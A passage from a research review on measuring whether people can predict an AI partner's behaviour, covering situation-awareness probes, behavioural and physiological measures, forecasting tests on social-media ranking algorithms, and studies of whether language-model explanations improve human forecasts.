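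With SAGAT, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer remaining actions, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. Four controllers who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and two who did well only on questions about the future averaged eight. With SPAM, controllers who were slower to answer questions about the future tended to have more remaining actions, though this link was weak. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers attend to the present at the expense of the future.

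Twelve people is a small sample for that conclusion. Every question had two possible answers, and "doing well" meant getting at least two out of three right, which someone guessing would manage half the time. Still, an earlier chess study by the same group found a similar division. Questions about the current position separated good players from novices, but only questions about the future of the game separated masters from intermediate players. Both results are reasons to report projection separately. If awareness of the present and awareness of the future can change in opposite directions, a total score could hide both effects, including the one that a study of whether people can predict an AI is meant to measure.

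### Which method is better, and does asking disturb the work?

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. She concluded that SAGAT is highly sensitive, meaning that it detects differences in awareness, and that SPAM is less sensitive. Scores from the two methods predicted performance about equally well.

Endsley created SAGAT, so she has a stake in the answer. The finding about performance is the safer of the two because the meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues, who are critics of her work, had a similar result. Green and colleagues cite both sources for the view that SAGAT and SPAM are reliable and predict performance about equally well, though the correlations Bakdash and colleagues found were modest.

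The longest-running argument is over whether the questions change what they are supposed to measure. SAGAT stops the work and hides the scene, so people have to answer from memory. With SPAM, people can still see the scene, but answering questions adds to their work. Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, used SAGAT and live probes with the same ten controllers, in a simulation where pilots could change course without telling anyone. In half of the trials, a small window showed each aircraft's intended altitude, heading or speed, much as Wang and colleagues' arrows showed the AI cook's next moves. With the window, controllers were far more aware of which aircraft were following their advice, but their mental workload also rose.

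The controllers thought that SAGAT might intrude on their work and that the live probes did not, but people may not notice when a question has interfered with their work. Durso and colleagues found that the controllers who were slowest to pick up the telephone had spotted more errors in an earlier session. They suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present are more reluctant to divert their attention to a call. If so, a live question does compete with the work for attention, and a ready signal lets people postpone the distraction but doesn't remove it. Endsley and colleagues did not settle the matter either. Their measures of awareness gave such different results that they declined to conclude which were valid.

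Researchers can check whether probes disrupt play in their own study by including some games without them. If scores fall or collisions rise in the ten seconds after a pause, compared with similar stretches of uninterrupted games, the pause disrupted play. The same comparison can show whether players who are repeatedly asked "Which pot will it use?" start watching for the answer, which would improve the skill the researchers want to measure.

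### Reading prediction from behaviour

People's actions also show what they expect. Collecting this evidence takes none of their time, and a game log records most of it automatically. But an action is harder to interpret than an answer to a probe, because there is nearly always another possible reason for it.

Collisions and blocked moves are the easiest to count, but the count is only meaningful relative to how often the two cooks could have collided. In Wang and colleagues' Clear Division kitchen, the cooks' routes hardly crossed, so a player could have avoided collisions without knowing anything about the AI. Waiting time is even more ambiguous, because a player who stops short of a doorway may have no idea what the AI cook will do, or may know exactly and be letting it through.

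Eye movements can show what a person expects before they act on it. If a player glances at a pot before the AI cook turns towards it, they may be expecting the cook to go there. But players also look at pots to see whether the soup is done, so it is useful to compare how often they look at a pot just before the AI cook goes there with how often they look at it when the cook is about to go somewhere else.

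When a person supervises an AI and can overrule it, stepping in before an error suggests that they saw it coming, while stepping in afterwards shows that they noticed it. Durso and colleagues tested noticing by planting errors in two of their sessions, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly. Controllers caught about half of them. The number they caught helped to explain an expert's rating of their work, but not how many actions they left undone, which was the measure that seemed to depend on thinking ahead. The researchers concluded that spotting errors probably depends on attending to the present.

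Someone who overrules the AI every time will prevent every error without predicting any of them, so a researcher who measures prediction by early interventions also has to count the unnecessary ones. To identify these, the researcher can rerun the AI from the same point without the person and see whether it goes wrong.

Some actions rely on a guess about what the partner will do. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) describe each action in Overcooked by what must be true before it can happen and what it makes true afterwards. They can then find cases in the log where one cook's action made the other's possible, such as when one cook puts an onion on the counter in the middle of the kitchen and the other picks it up. They count the exchange as constructive only if it contributes to the team's goal and the cooks are not just passing the onion back and forth.

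A player who leaves an onion on the counter for the AI cook evidently expects, or at least hopes, that the AI will take it. If the onion stays there, the expectation was wrong. Biswas and colleagues found few constructive exchanges between people and leading trained agents, because the agents often did not respond to partners who tried to cooperate. A single refusal is therefore better evidence about the agent than about the player. If the player is still leaving onions after the tenth refusal, that is stronger evidence about how well the player predicts the agent.

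This was hard to see from the teams' scores, because a person can make up for an AI that contributes almost nothing, and the team can still deliver plenty of soup. Green and colleagues likewise advise against inferring awareness from performance alone.

### Measures of fluency

Roboticists have a standard set of timing measures for how smoothly a person and a robot work together, which the robotics researcher Guy Hoffman calls fluency. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, in *MAD-TN*, explain his four measures:

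- Human idle time is the time during which the person is doing nothing.
- Robot idle time is the time during which the robot is doing nothing.
- Concurrent activity is the time during which both are active.
- Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the step that depends on it. It is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

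Dividing each by the length of the task makes it possible to compare tasks of different lengths.

Functional delay is the most informative measure of prediction, because a negative value means that one partner started their part before the other had finished. Suppose the AI cook puts an onion on the counter at 10.0 seconds and the player reaches for it at 10.4, a functional delay of 0.4 seconds. If the player started walking to the counter at 9.2 seconds and the researcher counts the walk as part of the step, the delay is −0.8 seconds. The same movements can therefore look like anticipation or a slow response depending on where the researcher decides the step begins, so the researcher should decide this before anyone looks at the data.

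A player can start too early. Isaacson and colleagues also measure resource delay, the time between one partner being ready to use something and the other making it available. A player who reaches the counter at 8.0 seconds and waits two seconds for the onion has a resource delay of 2. One who arrives at 13.0 seconds, when the onion has been there for three seconds, has a resource delay of −3. The first player foresaw the handover but misjudged when it would happen. A value near zero suggests that the player predicted both the handover and its timing, though it could also be luck.

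None of these measures was designed to show what a person knows. Idle time depends heavily on how the work is organised, and Biswas and colleagues note that such measures are sensitive to the layout of the kitchen. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot, either taking turns or working at the same time. They spent less time idle when they worked at the same time, which would be expected even if they could not predict the robot any better. Changes in these measures also do not reliably affect how fluent the work looks to observers. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023), Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues varied the measures in videos of a real robot, and most of the viewers' ratings did not change.

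### Anticipation or fast reaction

A player who gets out of the AI cook's way may have predicted its move or may just have quick reflexes. To tell which, the researcher needs to know whether the player started moving before the AI's choice became visible.

In this invented example, a kitchen has two aisles, each wide enough for one cook, with a pot at the end of each. The player is standing in the right-hand aisle.

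| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The AI cook picks up an onion. Both pots have room for it. |
| 0.7 s | The player presses the key to leave the right aisle. |
| 1.2 s | The AI cook takes its first step towards the right aisle. |
| 1.8 s | The AI cook enters the aisle, which is now empty. |

Nothing on the screen showed which pot the cook would use until 1.2 seconds. The player moved half a second before that, so they were not reacting to the cook's step. People need roughly 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see, so even a key press at 1.3 seconds would have been too early to be a reaction. From about 1.4 seconds onwards, the researcher cannot tell from the timing alone whether the player reacted quickly or predicted the cook's choice and acted late. The researcher should record the moment of each key press, because the game's time steps, at a fifth of a second each, are too coarse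 for such small differences.

The first visible sign may be something other than a step. If an arrow pointing right had appeared on the screen at 0.3 seconds, the player could have been reacting to the arrow. The AI cook might also turn its head, or hesitate in a way that regular partners learn to recognise. One way to find the first sign is to show recordings to people who have never played with this agent, pause the recordings at successive points, and note when viewers can name the pot more often than chance.

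One early move proves very little, because the player might have been leaving the aisle anyway. Suppose the AI cook picks up an onion 40 times while the player is in the right aisle, then goes right 20 times and left 20 times. If the player leaves early 14 of the times it goes right and 13 of the times it goes left, they tend to leave whichever way it goes. If they leave early 14 of the times it goes right but only 5 of the times it goes left, their departures are related to what the cook does next.

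The player may still not have predicted the cook's choice. The aisle was empty by 1.2 seconds, and an agent that reads the state of the kitchen at every step may have gone right because the way was clear. In that case the player caused the choice rather than foreseeing it, and figures like 14 and 5 would be the same either way. To find out, the researcher can restore the game to 0.7 seconds, keep the player in the aisle and run the agent 100 times. If the agent still usually goes right, the player's move anticipated its choice. If it now usually goes left, it was adapting to the player.

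### Skill and habit

Practised players collide less often with any partner because they steer better, leave more room and recover faster from mistakes. None of these skills requires knowledge of the particular AI. A player's habits may also happen to suit a certain agent, for example if the player always fetches onions from the left and serves on the right.

The researcher can separate these from prediction by changing the agent without changing how it looks. After several games with a cook that prefers the right-hand pot, half of the players switch to an equally good cook that prefers the left-hand one. Players who had learned to predict the first agent should do worse for a while, moving early to the wrong side. Players who relied on general skill should be affected much less. The other half keep the original agent, so the researcher can see how much of any change is due to tiredness or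 practice.

This shows that a player had expectations about the first agent, but not whether they could have put them into words. A well-timed probe could test that. If the game pauses at 0.9 seconds, just after the player has left the right aisle, and they say the cook is about to use the right pot, the answer and the movement support each other. If they say "left", they probably had some other reason for moving.

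### Signals from the brain and body

Pauses and questions interrupt the work, so researchers have looked for measures that do not. For this reason, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried to estimate all three levels of awareness from brain activity, other bodily signals and behaviour in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) A sensor could in principle track someone's awareness continuously, whereas freezing the task measures it only a few times.

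Physiological measures have had some success in tracking awareness in general. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they did several tasks at once, and measured their awareness with SAGAT. An index of engagement from electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, predicted the SAGAT scores of 29 people even after the researchers allowed for workload, difficulty and performance. A method that uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain showed no such relation in 24 people. SAGAT scores were about half as high when people only monitored automation as when they did the tasks themselves, which is discouraging for anyone whose job is to watch an AI work.

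The results are worse for projection. Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor while they worked on a version of the same task battery. The researchers froze the tasks from time to time and asked questions at each of the three levels. They trained a simple statistical model for each sensor to classify the person's awareness as high or low, combined the models and tested them on held-out data. EEG contributed most, followed by eye tracking.

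For perception and comprehension, the combined model did significantly better than random guessing and better than a baseline that always names the same class. For projection, it did not significantly beat that baseline, so the study did not show that the sensor data helped. Projection may still have physical signs that the study missed, because the sample was small and a constant guess is hard to beat if most answers at one level fall into the same class. The probes also covered only the state of the tasks and did not test whether people could work out a partner's plans.

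These models also depend on the method they might replace, because their training labels for high and low awareness come from people's answers to freeze probes. If the probes are poor, the model will learn to reproduce poor scores. Even a model that classified projection perfectly would show only that a player was probably forecasting well or badly. To find out which pot the player expects the AI cook to use, a researcher would still have to ask the player or watch what they do.

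## Testing prediction on new cases

A probe during a game tests predictions about the current situation, and the player may have seen the AI-controlled cook in almost the same situation a minute earlier. To test whether people can apply what they have learned, researchers have to give them new cases. Such a test needs no live partner, so it also suits AIs that people don't work with in real time, such as a program that ranks posts in a news feed.

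### Observe, practise, forecast

The basic test has three stages. People first watch the AI's inputs and outputs. They then practise predicting what it will do in a series of cases, finding out after each one what it did. Finally, they predict its behaviour in new cases without being told whether they were right. The test can use any of the five targets described earlier, and the same baselines apply.

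Practice lets people discover before the test that their first idea was wrong. Withholding feedback in the last stage keeps them from learning during the test. Otherwise, they would know more at the thirtieth forecast than at the first, and their average score would not reflect what they knew at either point.

Early studies such as *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) asked people to predict how an AI would answer questions about photographs. Some participants in that study practised with feedback before the test.

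### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, used this procedure with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant worked with one algorithm, so each algorithm had about 50 participants. The posts were all political and came from real Twitter/X feeds. Participants saw each post's text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

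Participants began with a feed of 12 posts, six from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth. They could add more posts, eight at a time, and had to study the feed for at least a minute. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then practiced on ten pairs of posts, picking the post in each pair that they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, with a bonus of ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the number expected from guessing. Afterwards they described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

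The researchers argue that an algorithm can be very complicated and still be easy to predict. A large language model that separates political posts from others has billions of parameters, but people can guess most of its verdicts because they know what politics is. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- **Available.** The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes meets this condition, because people expect it and the number is on every post. Ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation does not, because hardly anyone would think to look.
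- **Compact.** The algorithm's behaviour fits a single idea. Ranking by severe toxicity does, even though a neural network computes the score. An algorithm that favours good writing or bad writing, depending on how many likes the post has, does not.
- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Two people who sort posts by date will get the same order as a program that does so. If the researchers rank posts by likes and then swap some of them at random, a person who counts likes correctly will often be wrong. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI shares human values.)

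Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, how factual the post sounded and how well it was written. People predicted these correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6 percent for the hardest of the five and 61.6 percent for the easiest of the others. People did little better than chance at predicting the algorithm that counted first-person pronouns, even though it takes only a few lines of code.

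The statistical test looked for a three-way interaction, meaning that meeting all three conditions does more for accuracy than the separate effects of each condition and each pair would add up to. For a typical participant, the fitted model predicts 48 percent accuracy when an algorithm meets none of the conditions. Adding the separate effects of the conditions and the pairs brings this only to 57 percent, which is odds of about 1.35 to 1. The interaction then multiplies the odds by e^1.826, or about 6.2:

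1.35 × 6.2 ≈ 8.4, and 8.4 / (1 + 8.4) ≈ 0.89

None of the other effects was statistically significant. (Popowski and colleagues describe 6.2 as the odds ratio between meeting all three conditions and meeting none. By their own coefficients that ratio is about 9, so the slip understates their result.)

The "if and only if" claim is still too strong. People correctly predicted the noisy version of the likes algorithm more than 60 percent of the time even though it failed the third condition, and the researchers accept that the conditions are matters of degree. They also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions. They suggest ways to measure this, such as asking people to list the rules that come to mind when they see a feed, but did not use these measures in the experiment.

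The paper states several other limits. The experiment covered one kind of system and used only political posts, which probably made differences in tone easier to spot. Few of the algorithms resembled those that platforms use, and none was personalised. Participants had about 20 minutes, whereas people form their ideas about a real feed over weeks or months, while the feed itself changes. Predicting an algorithm's mistakes may also require some knowledge of its internal workings, which this test did not require. The choice of pairs is a further limit, because each pair set a post near the top of the ranking against one near the bottom. The 85 percent therefore applies to easy comparisons.

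### Right forecasts from wrong rules

One participant's algorithm took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its retweets and divided the result by its views. She put the post with fewer words on top and was right 26 times out of 30 (87 percent). Someone tossing a coin would do that well about three times in 100,000 attempts, so she had found a real pattern. The algorithm didn't use word count, but shorter posts in this collection tended to rank higher. Two other participants were almost always right because they ranked 15- to 17-day-old posts lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

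About 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or more while describing a rule that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Most people with a wrong rule did badly, and those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55 percent. Those whose description matched completely averaged 97.5 percent, so people who found the right rule had little trouble applying it. Finding it was harder, as only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that matched strongly or completely, and 125 of those had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

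A prediction test can also miss a wrong belief about an easy algorithm. Many people whose feed ranked posts by likes thought that retweets, replies or views mattered. In every pair of posts the researchers used, the post with more likes also had more retweets, replies and views, so a participant who believed the algorithm counted retweets and ignored likes could have scored 100 percent.

The word-count rule would have kept working as long as the posts came from the same source, because a forecast needs only a correlation. But someone who wants to change what an AI does needs to know what it responds to. If the rule's user had shortened her own post to make it rank higher, its rank would not have changed. The rule would also have failed without warning once longer posts started to do well.

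Participants' descriptions help guard against this problem, since nobody would have known about the word count without hers. But the descriptions are often too vague to check. More than 50 people described adding features to their rule after practice questions had contradicted it, and people who listed several features rarely said how they combined. One participant thought the algorithm involved views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Some combination of these would fit almost any feed, so the description is hard to refute and doesn't help much with prediction.

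### Choosing cases on which rival rules disagree

A more reliable check uses test cases on which the wrong rules give wrong answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Popowski and colleagues found that people did better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, although it did not count as compact and should have been unpredictable. Many of them had described unrelated rules, and a simulation showed that those rules could account for their scores. The researchers then ran a second study with posts chosen so that these rules no longer tracked the algorithm, and accuracy fell.

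They left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because of these correlations and partly because a formula with two ingredients is borderline compact. That was reasonable, but the gap between 85 and 54 percent therefore comes from algorithms chosen partly because they were easy to classify.

In an invented example, an AI cook always takes its onion to whichever pot already holds more onions. A player might instead believe that it prefers the right-hand pot, or that it goes to the nearer one. The researcher writes down what each rule predicts in every combination:

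| Fuller pot | Nearer pot | What the cook does | Forecast from "it uses the right pot" | Forecast from "it uses the nearer pot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Goes right | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Goes right | Right | Left |
| Left | Right | Goes left | Right | Right |
| Left | Left | Goes left | Right | Left |

Suppose that in ordinary games the first row makes up 70 percent of cases and the others 10 percent each. Either wrong rule then predicts the cook's choice correctly 80 percent of the time. In a test with equal numbers from each row, both drop to 50 percent, while a player who knows the real rule still predicts every case correctly. Errors can also show which wrong rule a player believes. A player who is wrong whenever the fuller pot is on the left, and only then, evidently believes the cook always chooses the right-hand pot.

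Researchers can take the rival rules from pilot participants' descriptions, from whatever stands out most on the screen, and from what people would do in the AI's place. No list will be complete, so a high score rules out only the rules on the list. A player may have found another rule that nobody thought of, as the participant with the word count did.

Some features are also hard to separate. Popowski and colleagues' use of extreme pairs probably made this worse, because the most popular posts tend to have the most of everything. Closer pairs would include more posts with many likes and few retweets. The researcher could edit the numbers, but a post with 50,000 likes and three views would look absurd. An artificial case may also be so unlike a trained network's training data that the network behaves in ways people would never see in normal use. A balanced test is also a poor measure of everyday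 accuracy, so the researcher needs a second score from an ordinary sample.

### Testing what an explanation adds

Language models can explain their answers, and an explanation ought to make a model easier to predict. The two-phase test mentioned earlier tests whether it does. The forecaster predicts the model's answer to a changed question, first without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and then after seeing it. The difference in accuracy between the two phases measures how much the explanation helped.

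*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A forecaster then has to predict how the model will answer when asked whether starfish swim. A forecaster who knows that starfish crawl might expect the model to answer no, but would expect yes after reading the explanation. If the model answers no, the explanation has turned a correct forecast into a wrong one, even though the answer about dolphins was true.

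Suppose a study has 100 such questions, and forecasters get 62 right without the explanations and 70 right with them, a gain of eight percentage points. That gain might come from 14 forecasts that changed from wrong to right and six that changed from right to wrong. A study should report both numbers, because in those six cases the explanation misled someone. If the explanations made no difference overall, a changed forecast would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 percent of the time. A hundred questions would therefore be too few to show that explanations like these help.

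People who answer twice also have twice as long to think. A second group that answers each question twice, without an explanation either time, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra time.

### What recent studies of explanations found

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test with 28 student volunteers. The students predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that took a little reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without the model's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

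Hong and Roth's human results don't support their conclusion that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for language models. Each phase had 700 forecasts, and if these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may come from looking a second time. Hong and Roth give an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. A participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and thought this settled what the model would say about police officers.

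The study's main purpose was to compare ways of changing the question. Hong and Roth devised four kinds of change, which they call pragmatic perturbations because they draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation:

- replacing a word, so that a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car becomes one about a sports car
- altering a quantity, so that "all birds" becomes "some birds"
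- adding a fact, for instance that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger
- reversing an assumption, as in asking whether the president would visit Berlin if France had a president and no king

They compared these with changed questions that language models had written. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two to six points on the four pragmatic kinds and changed it by between −2 and +1 points on the others. These differences mean little, because there were only 100 forecasts of each kind in each phase, so one point is a single forecast. The differences in difficulty are much firmer. Before seeing any explanation, people were right 82 percent of the time when a quantity had changed but only 36 percent of the time when an assumption had, which is worse than a coin toss. A researcher who tested only one kind of change could have concluded that people predict GPT-4 well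 or that they can't predict it at all, depending on the kind.

The table sets these results beside those of three other recent studies.

| Study | Behaviour to predict | Who made the forecasts | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, human part | GPT-4's yes/no answers | 28 people | Up 2 points |
| Hong and Roth, automated part | Three models' yes/no answers | Two language models | Up 30 to 32 points on average for the weaker, 15 to 16 for the stronger |
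| *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) | GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries and medical suggestions | Nobody; people checked outputs against explanations | No comparison without explanations; 81 to 89 percent of the expected content appeared in summaries, 51 to 59 percent in medical suggestions |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) | Three small models' answers about a passage | One language model, GPT-5-mini | From down 1 point to up 24, depending on the explanation |
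| *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) | Two models' unexpected behaviour | Five language models | Trained explanations helped weak forecasters and misled strong ones |

In the study of summaries and medical suggestions, a language model split each explanation into separate points, such as that a summary should include the key event. People then checked whether a new article contained such an event and whether the model's summary included it. The results are hard to interpret without a first phase, because any competent summary mentions the key event and readers might have expected most of that 81 to 89 percent without an explanation. The low figure for medical suggestions is more informative because it means the model often did not do what its explanation implied. But the language model split only 57 percent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 percent of those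 for summaries, so some of the mismatch may come from the method. The researchers respond that the outputs matched perfectly when they had the model write them to follow the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared feature attributions with rationales that models write about their own answers. To produce a feature attribution, a program outside the model alters parts of the input and reports which part most affects the answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions and counted how often GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer exactly. The two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage.

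Naming the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference, presumably because a single word gives too little information. When another language model rewrote the attribution as a smoother sentence, the gain was only about 2 points, so the benefit did not come from readability. Justifications the model wrote after answering added about 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering added 18 to 24.

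Most of that last gain had little to do with the particular model being predicted, so the result is a weaker case for showing people a model's reasoning than it appears. Reading Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in forecasting the other two models by an average of 18 points, compared with about 20 when it read those models' own reasoning. The reasoning mostly conveyed information about the passage, which would help to predict any competent reader. In one example, it included the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, the subject of the changed question, and GPT-5-mini correctly switched its forecast to "no answer". Like the participant who counted words, GPT-5-mini could be right without having learned much about the system it was predicting.

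The August 2026 study used behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The forecaster reads the original conversation and judges whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

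The two models whose explanations helped weak forecasters and misled strong ones had been trained on these investigations. Before training, their explanations helped none of the five forecasters. The trained models' explanations probably helped the weak forecasters because those forecasters can work out little from a long conversation, so even an unreliable hint helps. The study also gave strong forecasters three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none led to better predictions than the conversation alone. One likely reason is that the tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. One tool's descriptions stated this link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

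### Language models in place of people

Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers are the only people in the table who forecast anything, mainly because forecasting takes people so much time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* needed a forecast for every combination of 1,204 pairs, three models and six kinds of explanation, which makes more than 21,000. At one a minute, people would take about 360 hours.

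There is little evidence that language models forecast as people do. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model gave the same forecast as people on 60 percent of the questions without explanations and 59 percent with them. Agreement that low can arise without any similarity in how the two think. If a language model is right 80 percent of the time (an assumed figure), people are right 63 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on

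0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.37 ≈ 0.58

of yes/no questions.

The language models' gains were also inflated because they could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. One example is the weaker model's forecasts from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, on changed questions that GPT-4 had written. Without the explanations, it declined 43 percent of the questions and got 48 percent of the total right. With them, it declined 9 percent and got 81 percent right, a gain of 33 points. Most of that gain came from answering more questions, since its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84 to 88 percent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69 to 85 percent, a gain of 16 points. People's accuracy on questions of this kind went from 46 to 47 percent, so a sizeable gap remains even after this adjustment,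 though the human sample was small.

Language models seem better suited to checking than to forecasting. In the study of summaries and medical suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo also did the human checkers' task of deciding whether a text contained a given point. On news summaries, its chance-corrected agreement with individual people ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 to 0.71 between people. These results are a good reason to let the model score outputs, but they don't measure how well people would have forecast those outputs.

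Using language models as forecasters leaves open several questions about people. A language model has the whole explanation in front of it each time it makes a forecast, whereas a person may skim it, misunderstand it, forget it within an hour, or be working on something else at the same time. People also learn from watching an AI and from their mistakes, but none of these tests of explanations gave the forecaster practice with feedback. A language model may also predict another one well because the two learned from similar text and tend to give the same answers, an advantage people do not have.

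The explanations in the August study affected weak and strong forecasters differently, so a researcher also has to test people to learn which of the two they resemble before using either as a substitute. A sensible compromise would be to have language models rank many explanations by how helpful they find them, then run the two-phase test with people on a few from the top of the ranking and a few from the bottom. Without the ones from the bottom, the researcher could not tell whether the ranking holds for people.

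## How self-reports relate to behavioural measures

Few studies of AI partners both ask people how well they can predict the AI and test how well they actually predict it. Most of the evidence on how the two measures relate comes from research on situation awareness in general, where researchers have often compared self-ratings with answers to probe questions.

### Ratings against probes

Mica Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis compared scores from SAGAT and SPAM, the two best-known probe methods, with several self-rating scales, including SART. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 systematic reviews, summarises her results. Some studies found a moderate correlation between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Two related scales, one for crews and one for military missions, gave inconsistent results. A scale for uneventful tasks agreed with SAGAT in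 one train-driving simulation.

Bakdash and colleagues pointed out that selecting significant results can exaggerate a relation. A tally like this one can also understate it, because small studies often miss a weak relation. If the true correlation between ratings and probe scores were 0.26, a study of 30 people would find a significant correlation only about 28 percent of the time.

*Will You Be Aware?* (2025) studied 30 people who each went through two incidents while using augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view. The researchers labelled each person's awareness as good or poor from their answers to questions, and self-rated SART scores correlated with these labels at 0.26. The researchers call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between the incidents rather than between people.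 In one incident, 21 people had good awareness and the average SART score was 16.1, while in the other, 15 people did and the average was 13.7. If people gave themselves lower scores in the harder incident, that would produce a positive correlation even if none of them could tell how well they had done compared with anyone else.

Endsley argues that ratings mostly reflect people's confidence and workload, not what they know. In some of the studies she reviewed, SART scores rose with a standard measure of workload, and self-rated awareness rose with confidence. The most direct evidence comes from a study that recorded accuracy and confidence on the same probes. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident in their answers but to get fewer of them right. People who have just done well may also rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

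When two measures disagree, comparing each with performance can help show which one is wrong. Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, used a freeze probe, a rating after the task and an interview about critical incidents to assess people doing a military planning task. Only the probe scores correlated significantly with performance, and the three methods did not correlate significantly with one another.

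### Validity and reliability of each kind of measure

The 2026 review covers 38 tools and at least 477 studies. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice because probes have the strongest evidence that they measure awareness and not something else. SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64 percent. The review acknowledges that the evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley's own meta-analyses, although many other researchers ran the underlying studies.

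There is much less evidence that probes are reliable, meaning that repeated or similar questions give similar results. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 out of 1. The review found no evidence on the reliability of live probes.

The evidence that self-ratings are valid is weak. The little evidence on their reliability is favourable. For example, one questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.76 when nursing students answered it. The review found no evidence on the reliability of SART, the most popular scale.

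Experts can also watch someone work and rate their awareness. The reliability of these ratings varies between tools, and is often lower for awareness than for skills that observers can see, such as communication. It is also uncertain whether the ratings measure awareness. Physiological measures correlate with probe scores in some studies, but they also respond to workload and stress, and eye tracking captures only perception. The review found no reliability figures for the physiological measures.

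Unreliable probes weaken any correlation with ratings, so they could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.76 and the probes 0.55, about the middle of the range for the nursing students. A perfect correlation would then be observed as about 0.65 (√(0.76 × 0.55)), and an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.40. Even with a true correlation of 0.40, ratings would be a poor substitute for a test.

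### Rating AI partners in Hanabi

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of AI agents with how the agents play. In the study, 241 people played Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which of eight agents they had. The first game with each agent was practice. After each set of four games, people rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable". During play, they could also press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable".

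The researchers summed six of the ratings, including those two, into a single teamwork rating. They correlated this rating with features of the agents' play in games between AIs and with the scores of human-AI teams. One agent made random moves, and the table shows the main correlations with and without that agent.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
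|---|---|---|
| How closely consecutive moves by the two partners are related | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows will fail | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |

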